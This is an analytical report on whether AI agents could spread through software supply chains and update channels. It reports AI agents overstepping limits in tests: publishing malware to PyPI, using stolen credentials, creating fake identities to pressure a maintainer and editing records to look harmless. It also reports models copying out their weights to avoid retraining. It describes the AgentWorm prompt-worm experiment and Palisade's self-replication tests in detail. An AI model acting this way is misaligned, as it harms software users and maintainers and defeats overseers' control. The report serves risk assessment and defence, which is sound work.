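Likhith saw a much greater threat. He called OpenClaw exceptionally valuable for an attacker to plant because it has broad access to the machine and runs as a background service that survives restarts and continues after the owner updates or removes Cline. But Plate found that the tampered release neither installed nor started that service. Plate's account fits better with the maintainers' finding that the only change was a script to install the OpenClaw package. Both men work for companies that sell protection against this kind of attack, so Plate had no commercial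 reason to play it down.

OpenClaw also needs access to a model, as one LWN reader pointed out, and nobody has reported that the intruder supplied a key for one. The agent probably went unused on most of the affected machines.

The case clearly meets only the first of the three tests for uncontrolled proliferation, since the owners had agreed to install Cline but not OpenClaw. The second test is less clear. OpenClaw stayed on the machine after its owner updated Cline, because npm treats the two as separate packages, but it could have stayed there without running. The case fails the third test because owners could remove OpenClaw with npm's ordinary uninstall command, and the advisory included instructions for doing so. The release also contained nothing that would copy OpenClaw to other machines, so the number of copies stopped growing when people stopped installing version 2.3.0.

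Cleanup still depended on each owner hearing about the problem. Some copies of OpenClaw are presumably still on the machines of developers who never read the advisory. Those copies are harmless unless someone sets them up, but a tampered update that installed a working agent would also leave copies on the machines of owners who hadn't heard about it.

### Copying an agent as text files

The Cline intruder installed an agent framework, which is the bulkiest part of an agent that uses a hosted model. In March 2026, *Personality Self-Replicators*, by a writer who uses the name eggsyntax, argued that such an agent hardly needs to carry the framework when it copies itself. A handful of identity files, about 50 kilobytes in all, distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another, and anybody can download the framework from a public repository. The agent therefore only has to put those files on another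 machine and get the framework running there. In eggsyntax's view, the models available at the time could already handle the technical side easily.

In eggsyntax's comparison, the agent's text files take up one megabyte, a generous allowance that includes any notes and history, while the weights of a model with 500 billion parameters take up about a terabyte, a million times as much. Over a slow home connection of 10 megabits per second, the text files would take about one second to upload and the weights about nine days.

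This kind of copying can be innocent. In one of eggsyntax's examples, an owner asks her agent to put a copy of itself on a rented server, and it does so while she sleeps. She now has two agents and still controls both. The worry is copies whose owners stop monitoring them, or that run on machines nobody is in charge of. Agents can also edit their own identity files, so the copies would start to differ. Those that happened to be better at spreading would then become more common, even if nobody had designed them to spread.

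The general idea is older than OpenClaw. In a later note, eggsyntax credited it to RepliBench, a set of replication tests that the UK's AI Security Institute published in April 2025. RepliBench includes agents that reach their model through a provider.

This argument is about agents that copy themselves to servers, but its point about size also applies to software updates. The tampered Cline package took up about 54 megabytes unpacked, roughly a thousand times as much as a typical set of identity files. A limit on update size might obstruct an agent that carried its own weights, but it wouldn't affect one that consisted of text.

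The author, eggsyntax, thinks these agents are unlikely to pose an existential threat, because an agent that has to borrow someone else's model is much less dangerous than a model that can steal its own weights and run them elsewhere. Eggsyntax expects harms closer to those of computer viruses: scams, spam, and computing power used at other people's expense. In a reply to a reader, eggsyntax put the chance of serious harm from such agents in 2026 at below 20%, excluding scams that people start themselves.

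### Accounts, money and a provider's tolerance

Most objections to eggsyntax's argument are about how hard it would be for a copied agent to get a machine, a model and a way to pay for both.

One reader who commented on *Personality Self-Replicators* doubted that agents could open the accounts they would need. Almost every agent this reader had used failed the common tests websites use to tell people from bots, at least without outside help. This was one person's experience in early 2026, and models have improved considerably since. The objection is also weaker for an agent that arrives in a software update, because it is installed on a machine that somebody has already set up and paid for. The agent would still need access to a model, which the copies of OpenClaw in the Cline case apparently lacked.

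Another reader, who ran an OpenClaw agent for research, thought money would be the obstacle, because an effective agent needed one of the best hosted models, and those were expensive to run for long periods. This reader doubted that agents could make enough from scams to support a growing population. In the post itself, eggsyntax points to free hosting services and to a wave of experiments in which agents try to earn their own income, but concedes that many of these fail. If most copies can't cover their costs, the population shrinks even if nobody tracks them down.

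The same reader found the agent very passive. It kept asking for permission, and the reader thought it would refuse to spread itself even if its owner wanted it to, because the hosted model it ran on tended not to do such things.

Such an agent depends most on the company that provides its model. Most users connect OpenClaw to Claude or GPT models, so Anthropic and OpenAI "hold a kill switch", according to Creative Collaboration's *The rise of Moltbook suggests viral AI prompts may be the next* (2026). They could look for accounts that behave like bots and cut them off. In March, eggsyntax largely agreed, and expected the first wave of such agents to do limited harm because only a few companies had models good enough to run them. But providers would first have to find the agents among tens of trillions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) a day, and an agent could try to look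 like any other customer.

Anthropic and OpenAI can no longer stop all OpenClaw agents by cancelling accounts, if they ever could. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) chose four of their test models because these consistently ranked among the ten most used with OpenClaw on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models. All four come from Chinese developers that publish their models' weights, so any company with suitable hardware can offer them. OpenRouter's ranking leaves out people who buy access directly from Anthropic or OpenAI, so it doesn't show which models most OpenClaw users prefer, but it does show that an agent can use another provider if one cancels its account.

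This objection should also count for less now than it did in March, when the weakness of open models reassured eggsyntax. The reader with the research agent expected open models to match the best hosted models of early 2026 within six to nine months, and expected the danger to become much more serious when they did. That period is now about over, and open models have probably reached that level.

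However, an agent may not keep the same character when it moves to another model. *Persona self replication experiment* (2026) examines AI characters that users of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, had shared as prompts. OpenAI suppressed these characters by retraining its models, redirecting suspicious conversations and finally removing GPT-4o from its chat interface. Pasting one of the prompts into a different model did not reliably produce the same character. The experimenters transferred one character to another model with reasonable fidelity, but they had to train the new model further and use a more capable one as a helper.

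This limit matters to anyone who thinks of the character as what spreads. It matters less to the owner of a machine with an unwanted agent on it. A change in the agent's personality doesn't help the owner directly, though it could help indirectly if the agent also lost its tendency to make copies.

### The AgentWorm experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested whether harmful instructions could spread from one OpenClaw agent to another. They ran several copies of OpenClaw, with its code unmodified, on one isolated computer. Each copy had its own files, and the agents could communicate only through a simulated chat channel. The researchers infected the first agent themselves and then left the agents to interact.

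A trial counted as a success only if the next agent saved the worm's instructions in its own identity files, acted on them after a restart, and passed them on. The researchers used five models and combined three ways of delivering the worm with three kinds of harmful task. They ran each combination 50 times per model, for 2,250 trials.

The worm succeeded in 63% of trials. The rate varied widely by model, from 40% with Kimi-K2.5 to 84% with MiniMax-M2.5. It was 78% with DeepSeek-V3.2 and 56% with both GLM-5 and Nemotron-3-Super. Delivery through an add-on from OpenClaw's public marketplace worked best, at 82%. In a separate test, infections passed along chains of up to five agents, the longest the researchers allowed. An adapted version succeeded in 57% of trials on Hermes Agent, a framework by a different developer, though the researchers tested it with only one model.

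These rates probably overstate how well such a worm would do outside the laboratory, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Real chat channels contain many other messages, which would make the worm's less prominent. People also read those channels and might notice one agent asking another to change its configuration. Some owners have tightened OpenClaw's default settings, and some messaging platforms would cut or block the worm's text.

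A further limitation is that none of the study's five models came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The study therefore left out Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. According to Creative Collaboration, OpenClaw's own repository recommended that model, partly because it was better at resisting malicious instructions hidden in what an agent reads.

Zhang and colleagues also projected how the worm would spread among 40,000 agents, about the number of active OpenClaw installations in April 2026. They assumed that each infected agent meets five others per round. At the success rates of 40% to 84%, each infected agent would initially infect between 2 and 4.2 others per round. If owners cleaned 5% of infected agents each round, the share of agents infected at any given time would settle at 95% or more. If they cleaned half, it would settle between 37% and 58%. Because the meeting rate is assumed and the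 success rates come from the laboratory, these figures are more a warning about what could happen than a forecast. In the same model, the worm died out when each infected agent met only one other per round and owners cleaned half of the infected agents.

The worm spread only among agents that people had already installed, whereas the Cline release put agent software on new machines but apparently gave it nothing to do. The experiment is also no evidence that agents would spread on their own initiative, because the researchers wrote and started the worm.

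One of OpenClaw's existing settings stopped the worm completely. It confines the agent's tools to an isolated environment, so changes they make there don't reach the agent's real identity files. Zhang and colleagues examined 82 OpenClaw configuration files published on GitHub, and none had the setting switched on. People who publish their configuration may not be typical users, and only 14 of the files the researchers collected came from active deployments. Still, few owners seem to look for a protection that is off by default, and the researchers recommend that OpenClaw ship with it on.

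## Model weights as something an update can carry

The copies of OpenClaw described so far consisted of ordinary code and text, and relied on a separate model. An update can also deliver the model itself, as makers of browsers, phones and operating systems already do, often without asking their customers. Weights are easier to notice than most programs because they are much larger and need suitable hardware to run. They are also much harder to inspect, because nobody can tell what a model will do by reading its weights.

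### Size and transfer time

The size of a model's weights depends on how many parameters it has (the individual numbers that training sets) and how many bits the file uses for each one:

bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers often publish weights with 16 bits per parameter. They or others then make smaller versions with 8 or 4 bits by rounding the numbers, which reduces accuracy somewhat. A model with 30 billion parameters at 4 bits takes up 15 gigabytes. A connection of 100 megabits per second carries 12.5 megabytes per second, so the transfer takes 20 minutes. A model with a trillion parameters at 8 bits takes up a terabyte and would take about 22 hours to transfer at the same speed.

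| Weights | Size | Time at 100 megabits per second | Time at 1 gigabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Nano, the model in Chrome | About 4 GB | 5 minutes | Half a minute |
| 30 billion parameters at 4 bits | 15 GB | 20 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 122 billion parameters, the largest model that Air and colleagues copied | About 119 GB | 2 hours 40 minutes | 16 minutes |
| 1 trillion parameters at 8 bits | 1 TB | 22 hours | 2 hours 13 minutes |

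These are best cases, since real connections rarely run at full speed for hours.

### What an owner or network operator would notice

A 15-gigabyte download is similar in size to a new video game or a major system update, and most people would not notice it unless their disk was nearly full. But a one-terabyte download would not fit on many laptops and could use up a household's monthly data allowance.

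Sending weights is more conspicuous than receiving them, because home connections usually upload more slowly than they download. At 10 megabits per second, the 15-gigabyte model would take more than three hours to send, and a network operator could see a home computer uploading far more than usual. An update channel avoids this warning sign because the vendor's delivery network sends the weights, and the owner's machine only downloads a large file from an address it already trusts.

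Running a model is harder to overlook than downloading it. A language model produces text in tokens, and in the simplest designs the processor reads every weight once for each token, so the speed of the machine's memory limits how fast the model can run. With 15 gigabytes of weights, a laptop whose memory delivers 100 gigabytes per second can produce at most about seven tokens per second. If the weights don't fit in memory and the laptop must read them from disk at 5 gigabytes per second, each token takes three seconds. An agent that works over many steps may need many thousands of tokens, so the laptop's owner would probably notice a hot machine, a drained battery and other programs slowing down.

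Some newer designs reduce this load by using only part of the model for each token. The 122-billion-parameter model in the table uses about 10 billion parameters at a time, so it runs faster than its size suggests, but the machine still has to store all 122 billion.

In data centers, the machines best able to run a capable model are often the ones where another model would attract the least attention. Air and colleagues list signs that could reveal a model copying itself between servers, including large file transfers, unusual use of graphics processors and new programs that serve a model. But companies that work with AI produce the same signs every day. Each copy in the study's experiment also took only 30 to 60 minutes to set up, while organizations take a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion, according to a Mandiant report the study cites.

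### Why reviewers cannot read weights

Reviewers learn little from comparing two versions of a model's weights line by line, as they would with code, because further training can slightly change a large share of the numbers, and none of them has a meaning the reviewers could look up. According to Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025), every update to Gemini Nano is a complete new download, partly because the weights can differ significantly between versions.

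Developers test how a model behaves, which can miss behavior that appears only in situations they didn't test. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when the year was 2024. A tester who never set the year to 2024 would have found nothing wrong. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior. Researchers can partly interpret what happens inside a model, but not well enough to certify that its weights are harmless.

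An update can also change a model's behavior considerably without a multi-gigabyte download. For example, some of Chrome's AI features use LoRA weights, small sets of additional numbers that adapt the main model to a particular task such as proofreading. Chrome checks for new versions of these weights every day.

### Models that vendors already deliver

#### Chrome and the dispute over consent

Chrome checks a computer's hardware before it downloads Gemini Nano. It runs a short graphics test, then chooses a version of the model with about 4 billion parameters or one with about 2 billion. Google (2024) requires more than 4 gigabytes of graphics memory or, for running the model on the main processor, at least 16 gigabytes of ordinary memory and four processor cores. Chrome downloads nothing to phones or to computers that meet neither requirement. The computer also needs an unmetered connection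 and 22 gigabytes of free disk space, though Google's help page now says about 20.

The download became controversial in May 2026, after computer scientist Alexander Hanff published *Google Chrome silently installs a 4 GB AI model on your device* on his website, That Privacy Guy. Hanff had set up a new Chrome profile for an automated survey of websites, and nobody had touched the keyboard or mouse while it was in use. A log kept by the Mac's operating system showed that Chrome had still installed the model. The installation took 14 minutes and 28 seconds, an average of about 37 megabits per second including unpacking.

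According to Google's developer documentation, the download normally starts when a website or browser extension first asks to use the model. The documentation adds that on a new profile with scam detection switched on, a site can sometimes trigger the download just by checking whether the model is available, which might explain Hanff's result. Even in the normal case, the user may do no more than click or press a key on a web page, which few people would understand as agreeing to receive 4 gigabytes of weights.

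Hanff argues that Chrome broke the European Union's ePrivacy Directive, which requires consent before a company stores information on a user's device. The directive exempts storage that is strictly necessary for a service the user has explicitly requested, but Hanff says the exemption does not apply because Chrome works without the model.

In a statement quoted in 9to5Google's *Google Chrome takes up 4GB of storage on your computer for AI* (2026), Google replied that it had offered the model since 2024. It said the model powers scam detection without sending users' data to the cloud, and that in February it had begun rolling out a switch to remove the model.

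That reply covers removal but mostly leaves out prior consent. The switch was also less widely available than Google's statement might suggest. 9to5Google found it on a Windows computer but not on a MacBook running the same version of Chrome.

One difficulty for Hanff's legal argument is that, in the same few minutes, Chrome also fetched a list of revoked security certificates, which it stores without asking, and hardly anyone would want it to ask. The case therefore depends on whether on-device scam detection is similarly necessary to a browser. Hanff's argument about notice is stronger, since Google could easily have told users about a file of this size and even advises web developers to warn users how long model downloads will take.

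#### Apple, Android and Windows

Apple gives users less choice than Google does. Its AI features, called Apple Intelligence, arrive automatically with the 27.0 versions of its operating systems. Apple says they need up to 14 gigabytes of storage on its more powerful devices and up to 8 gigabytes on most others. MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Taking up 30GB+ on Some Macs Running macOS 27* (2026) reports that after a Mac owner installs macOS 27, the computer downloads a multi-gigabyte model the next time it is online, and the owner cannot prevent the download.

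The 30 gigabytes in that headline are more than twice Apple's stated maximum. Apple warns that storage use may temporarily exceed its figures around an update, while the device downloads new models and removes old ones. This probably explains at least part of the difference.

Apple also removed the setting that turned off Apple Intelligence as a whole. MacRumors' *Mac Users Reclaim Storage With New Apple Intelligence Removal Tool* (2026) reports that switching off individual features leaves the models on the disk. To delete the models and stop them from coming back, owners have to rely on an independent developer's open-source tool.

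The iOS 27 update switched the iPhone's AI features back on for people who had turned them off, as the security researcher Dormann (2026) pointed out. Users can still disable some features one at a time in the phone's parental controls. Leaving the decision to the owner has a weakness, because the vendor's next update can reset it.

Regulation has been a stronger restraint. Apple Intelligence does not currently work on devices bought in mainland China, where Apple says it is still working through regulatory requirements.

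Android phones receive Gemini Nano through a system service called AICore, which updates the model in the background. Google's *About Android AICore* explains that a phone keeps both the old and new versions for up to three days, so that it can switch back at once if the new one fails. This protects against a faulty model, but not against one that works normally for three days and misbehaves later. Storing both versions also takes up space, and Android Central's *Google finally explains why the AICore app is eating up your storage* mentions reports of AICore using as much as 11 gigabytes.

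Windows Update automatically downloads and installs Phi Silica, a small language model from Microsoft. One such update, described in Microsoft's *KB5096570* (2026), is only for Copilot+ PCs, which are newer computers with a chip designed for running AI models. Microsoft released new versions about once a month in the spring of 2025, usually with separate packages for different makes of processor. These computers have received regular model updates for well over a year, probably without most owners noticing.

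These deliveries are not uncontrolled proliferation, but they make background downloads of several gigabytes seem normal, so an owner has less reason to question one that an intruder has added.

These updates also leave models on machines where other software can use them. TrendAI, which sells security products, warns in *The Browser Is Now an AI Runtime* that any website with an ordinary secure connection can run Chrome's model, Gemini Nano, without a consent prompt or any sign that it is in use. The risk for spread is probably small at present, because Gemini Nano has at most about 4 billion parameters, while the smallest model that completed the whole copying task in Air and colleagues' experiment had 27 billion. The risk would be greater if vendors began installing models that could run an agent over many steps, because an unwanted agent would then not have to bring its own model.

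### Model hubs and file formats

Most people who run a model on their own hardware get the weights from a model hub, a public website that works much like a package registry. The largest is Hugging Face, where anyone with a free account can publish a model and nobody reviews it before it appears.

A hub can also act as an update channel. The publisher can replace a model's files at any time, and a program that requests the model by name normally receives the current version unless its developer has specified an earlier one. Anyone who uses the model this way therefore trusts whoever controls the publisher's account.

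Hugging Face scans uploaded files for known malware and for passwords or keys that publishers left in by mistake. It also checks files in an older format called pickle for dangerous instructions, and generally puts a warning on suspicious files instead of blocking the download. These scans can find harmful code, but they do not examine how a model behaves when it runs.

Pickle is Python's general method for saving data. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved data, which can call other functions on the computer. Opening a malicious file can therefore run an attacker's code before the user runs the model. The risk resembles that of npm's install scripts, but many people think of a model as data and may not expect opening one to run code. PyTorch, the most widely used toolkit for building models, long relied on pickle to save them. Since early 2025, it has refused by default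 to run arbitrary functions from these files.

Safetensors, a newer format that Hugging Face developed, avoids this problem because its files contain no instructions for a computer to follow. Each file starts with a list of the name, shape and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. GGUF, a format popular for running models on home computers, also stores the weights as plain data. The program that opens such a file may still have bugs, and some models come with separate code that runs only if the user allows it.

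A safe file format protects the computer while it loads a model, but neither the format nor a signature on the file ensures that the model will behave safely afterwards. The Anthropic model that inserted security flaws, for example, could have been stored in a safetensors file.

Model hubs also make the size of the weights less of a barrier to spread. In some of Air and colleagues' runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from its own machine, although nobody had suggested this. An agent based on a public model does not have to send its weights from the old machine, though the new machine must still download and store them.

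### Hardware as a limit on spread

Some people doubt that weights could spread widely because most machines can't run a capable model, and vendors' requirements support this point. Apple's most powerful on-device model needs 12 gigabytes of memory, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Most Powerful On-Device AI Now Requires iPhone 17 Pro* (2026). That excludes the basic iPhone 17, which was less than a year old when Apple announced the requirement. Apple has a strong incentive to make its models run on as many phones as possible, but it could not fit this one into the basic iPhone 17's 8 gigabytes.

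Servers are not much better suited. Air and colleagues acknowledge that only a small share of those reachable from the internet have suitable graphics processors. They think the main obstacle to self-replication outside the laboratory is probably finding such servers with weaknesses an agent could exploit. An update channel would remove part of this obstacle, because it reaches machines without anyone having to find or break into them. But it can't supply the missing hardware, so many of those machines would receive weights they couldn't use.

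Even if few machines can run a capable model, a widely distributed update could reach enough of them to be a serious problem. The tampered CCleaner reached 2.27 million users. If, purely as an illustration, one in a thousand of them had owned a machine able to run such a model, that would have been over 2,000 machines.

A counterargument is that smaller open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, keep improving. Air and colleagues tested two 35-billion-parameter models from successive generations on the same type of hardware. The older one never produced a working copy of itself, but the newer one sometimes did. The researchers also note that the newer model and the 27-billion-parameter model are small enough for the best consumer graphics cards. At 4 bits per parameter, the latter would take up 13.5 gigabytes, less than the maximum Apple now allows for its own AI features. However,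 the researchers ran both models on a data-center processor and did not show that heavily compressed versions would do as well.

Renting the hardware is another way around the limit. Air and colleagues estimate that a suitable processor rents for one to two dollars an hour, or roughly $9,000 to $18,000 a year for each copy that runs continuously. A criminal group could afford several copies, but an agent that had to earn the money itself might struggle. The company that owns the rented machine can also switch it off.

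For now, most personal computers and phones probably lack the hardware to run an agent that carries its own weights. That limit is likely to weaken as small models improve and owners replace their machines. If a published model turns out to be dangerous, nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded, so weights published in 2026 will still be available when an ordinary laptop has enough memory to run them.

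## Whether AI agents have tried to spread themselves

By early December 2026, AI agents had copied themselves in laboratories. They had also tampered with real software supply chains, without anyone asking them to, during tests that went wrong. There was no publicly known case of an agent spreading itself through a supply chain outside a test.

### Copying on instruction

A May 2026 study by Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, is probably the most detailed public test of copying by AI agents. In most runs, the researchers connected two isolated containers, which behave like separate computers. They gave an agent in one container a single written instruction to break into the other, take the login details it found there, and use them to install a working copy of a model and its framework. The agent got no further help. A run counted as a success if the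 new copy answered requests, even if it never attacked another machine.

The agents that ran on Qwen models, which the Chinese company Alibaba publishes openly, copied their own weights. The agents that ran on Claude and GPT models installed the largest of those Qwen models instead. The Claude and GPT results therefore show how well an agent can set up a different model on a machine it has broken into, which falls slightly short of self-replication.

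| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate without refusals | Success rate in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
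| Qwen3.5, 35 billion parameters | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6, 35 billion parameters | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion parameters | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |

Air and colleagues' main figures exclude runs in which a model refused. That makes sense for measuring ability, but GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time and succeeded in only 15% of all runs. Refusals are still weak protection, because they depended on how the researchers described the task and because anyone with a model's weights can remove its safety training.

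The samples are small. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 12 of 36 attempts, which is consistent with a true rate of anywhere from about 20% to 50%, so the researchers' conclusion that the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model already matches it is weakly supported. But the increase over time is much too large to be chance. The success rate of Anthropic's models rose from 6% with Opus 4, released in May 2025, to 81% with Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. OpenAI's models went from 0% to 33% in seven months.

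Nearly all of Claude's improvement was in the steps after the break-in. Opus 4 took full control of the target machine in every run but copied the weights across in only 8 of 36. Opus 4.5 copied them in 32 of the 37 runs it didn't refuse, but it produced a working copy in only six. Opus 4.6 could usually complete every step. The later steps matter more for update channels, because an agent that arrives in an update doesn't have to break in but still has to get a model running.

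The researchers also tested whether a copy could make further copies. In one demonstration, they gave the 27-billion-parameter model a single prompt on a rented machine in Canada, and it spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers stopped it after the third copy. The largest Qwen model succeeded less often further along a chain, in 19% of runs against the first target, 9% against the second and 6% against the third, although the targets also had different weaknesses.

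The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had already measured a similar rise with RepliBench, its set of replication tests. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 tests, according to AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. These tests cover separate steps, such as buying computing power from a cloud company or passing the identity checks that financial services require.

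In AISI's tests, models were best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at installing copies and keeping access to the machines. Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 had the same weakness in the Palisade study, and Opus 4.6 had largely overcome it, at least under easy conditions. AISI said a year ago that its tests were simplified and that models were unlikely to replicate successfully in real conditions.

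Both sets of tests mostly assumed powerful servers. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) looked instead at cheap internet-connected devices such as smart ovens and Android TV boxes. In their tests for Anthropic, a model with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole replication task. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them.

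Zhou and Freeman calculated that small models would catch up by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate. They extrapolated from easy tests, and Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) points out that Anthropic had removed some security steps from them. But if the estimate is right, hardware limits agents that carry their own weights less than the requirements of Apple's and Google's models suggest.

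Such an agent would also spread slowly, taking days to double its number of copies, so defenders would have more time to respond than they do with registry worms.

### Reasons for calm

The Palisade researchers gave their agents a lot of help. They told each agent what to do and which machine to attack. Every target had one easily exploited weakness, no firewall or intrusion detection, and suitable processors. The login details were in places where real web applications rarely keep them. The researchers also switched off the step in which an agent framework asks a person to approve each command.

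Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, said such test environments are often "like soft jelly", according to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*. He thought the research was valuable but expected the outcome to look far less frightening in a company with even moderate monitoring.

Jeff Watkins, an AI consultant interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, saw the self-replication hacks as fairly standard intrusion tasks carried out by an agent. He said a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not feasibly replicate because it needs too many resources. Other experts told the site that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored network would create a lot of suspicious traffic. Watkins was more worried about criminals using agents to speed up ordinary attacks.

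The argument from size is convincing for the largest models, but less so for the 27-billion-parameter model that crossed three continents. The argument from monitoring depends on organizations noticing intruders, which they often don't. When Claude models broke into three real organizations during misconfigured tests in 2026, the two that Anthropic could reach had not noticed the intrusions, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). But copying a model's weights would produce much more traffic than those intrusions did.

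O'Reilly's objection is a good reason to doubt that agents could spread across the internet by hacking today. But it mostly concerns breaking into computers, so it matters less for update channels.

### Copying without instruction

An agent that copies itself when told to may never do so on its own. AISI found no evidence in 2025 of models spontaneously trying to replicate, even as their test scores rose. The UK government also said that no model in AISI's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behavior.

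Other researchers have set up conditions that led models to make such attempts, and Air and colleagues list several examples. In 2025, Zhang, Yu, Guo and Shao found that more than half of the models they tested tried to replicate when they had access to a cluster of servers and came under operational pressure. In 2024, Meinke and colleagues found that some models tried to copy their weights elsewhere after learning that their developers would replace them.

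In an experiment the same year, Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to copy out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, depending on the setup, compared with 0.5% in the control condition. The low control rate suggests that the tendency depended almost entirely on the situation.

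Tests of Claude Opus 4 in 2025 found attempts to write self-propagating worms, according to Anthropic documentation reported by The Stack. Scientists linked to Alibaba described an experimental agent that left its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission, according to Live Science. Mining could provide money for an agent that had to pay for its own servers, though it is not itself a form of copying.

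This evidence shows that a report of no spontaneous attempts applies only to the situations tested. It does not establish that agents have a lasting drive to reproduce.

### Unrequested attacks on the supply chain

#### The AISI incident

In July 2026, AISI gave agents a cybersecurity challenge in which they had to find protected data on a simulated network. It ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of those runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations between July 25 and July 28.

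Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent.

One AI agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. When somebody challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. A human maintainer refused the code. The false contributor to XZ Utils had succeeded with similar pressure, but over years.

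AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on the morning of July 28, and the institute stopped every run within an hour. The behavior had started three days earlier, and no system was monitoring the runs in real time. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but it admitted that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being careful, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

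The conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately given the agents open access to the internet and switched off the filters that developers use to block misuse. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone. Mistakes in some of the prompts also led the agent to believe it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended task. These mistakes can't be the whole explanation, because in other runs the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly and still went beyond it.

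AISI had mixed evidence and could not be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional scenario.

Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks "going rogue" is a misleading term for such behavior. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she told Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety company Apollo Research, took it more seriously because agents from several developers kept choosing methods that nobody had authorized. The two views are compatible, since people set the goal and left internet access open, as Mitchell says, but did not tell the agents to attack a volunteer's software project.

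The agents were trying to solve the challenge throughout, and AISI describes no attempt by any of them to copy itself. In the closest case, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing accounts and files it had created. Later agents found and used these, so the accounts outlasted the agent that opened them without it needing to copy itself.

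#### A malicious package on PyPI

In one of the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed on July 30, Mythos 5 got further than the agent in AISI's test. It was attempting a similar challenge and had been told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but Anthropic and its testing partner had mistakenly left the connection open. The agent published a malicious package on PyPI, which stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems before PyPI's security systems automatically removed it. One of the 15 belonged to a security company that scans packages for malware, and the agent used credentials from that system to reach one of the company's databases.

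The agent needed an email address before it could publish anything. It tried and failed to get money for a phone number, then found a free email provider and opened a PyPI account. This weakens an objection that a reader of *Personality Self-Replicators* made in early 2026, that agents can't open the accounts they would need to spread.

In July, Anthropic said that Claude had believed the registry was part of a simulation. In a fuller assessment, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude had disregarded considerable evidence to the contrary. When the company reran the model from points in the original record with stronger hints that the internet was real, it became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but mostly continued. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

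Anthropic then built a simulated version of the scenario. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of trials, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about these rates because the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated.

These results make it harder to excuse Mythos 5's behavior in the AISI test as an honest mistake, but they don't settle the matter, because they concern a different run and Anthropic had not yet assessed AISI's records when it published the results.

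Also in July, OpenAI models trying to complete cybersecurity evaluations broke out of their test environment and into production servers at the model hub Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

In the PyPI case, an agent used a registry to distribute ordinary malware, which is almost the reverse of the Cline case. Anthropic found that the agent had not tried to copy itself out.

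### Outside tests

No public report appears to describe an agent that spread itself through an update channel on its own initiative outside a test. AISI found no clear indication that even lesser behavior, like that in its July incident, has occurred outside testing.

The closest reports from the following months also describe tests. In August, ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other* (2026) summarized an Anthropic experiment in which three groups of Claude agents, with conflicting assignments on the same virtual machine, attacked one another. In September, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red, its internal system for finding weaknesses, had discovered malicious instructions that agents copied into their own emails and files. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw no effect outside the simulation. As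 in the AgentWorm experiment, the instructions spread between agents that were already running.

The best evidence that nothing worse has happened comes from a search Anthropic ran after its July disclosures. The company scanned about 481 million transcripts, including records of safety tests and training, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. The search found four incidents, all from cybersecurity tests, and no others of similar or greater severity. In all four, the models stuck to their assigned tasks.

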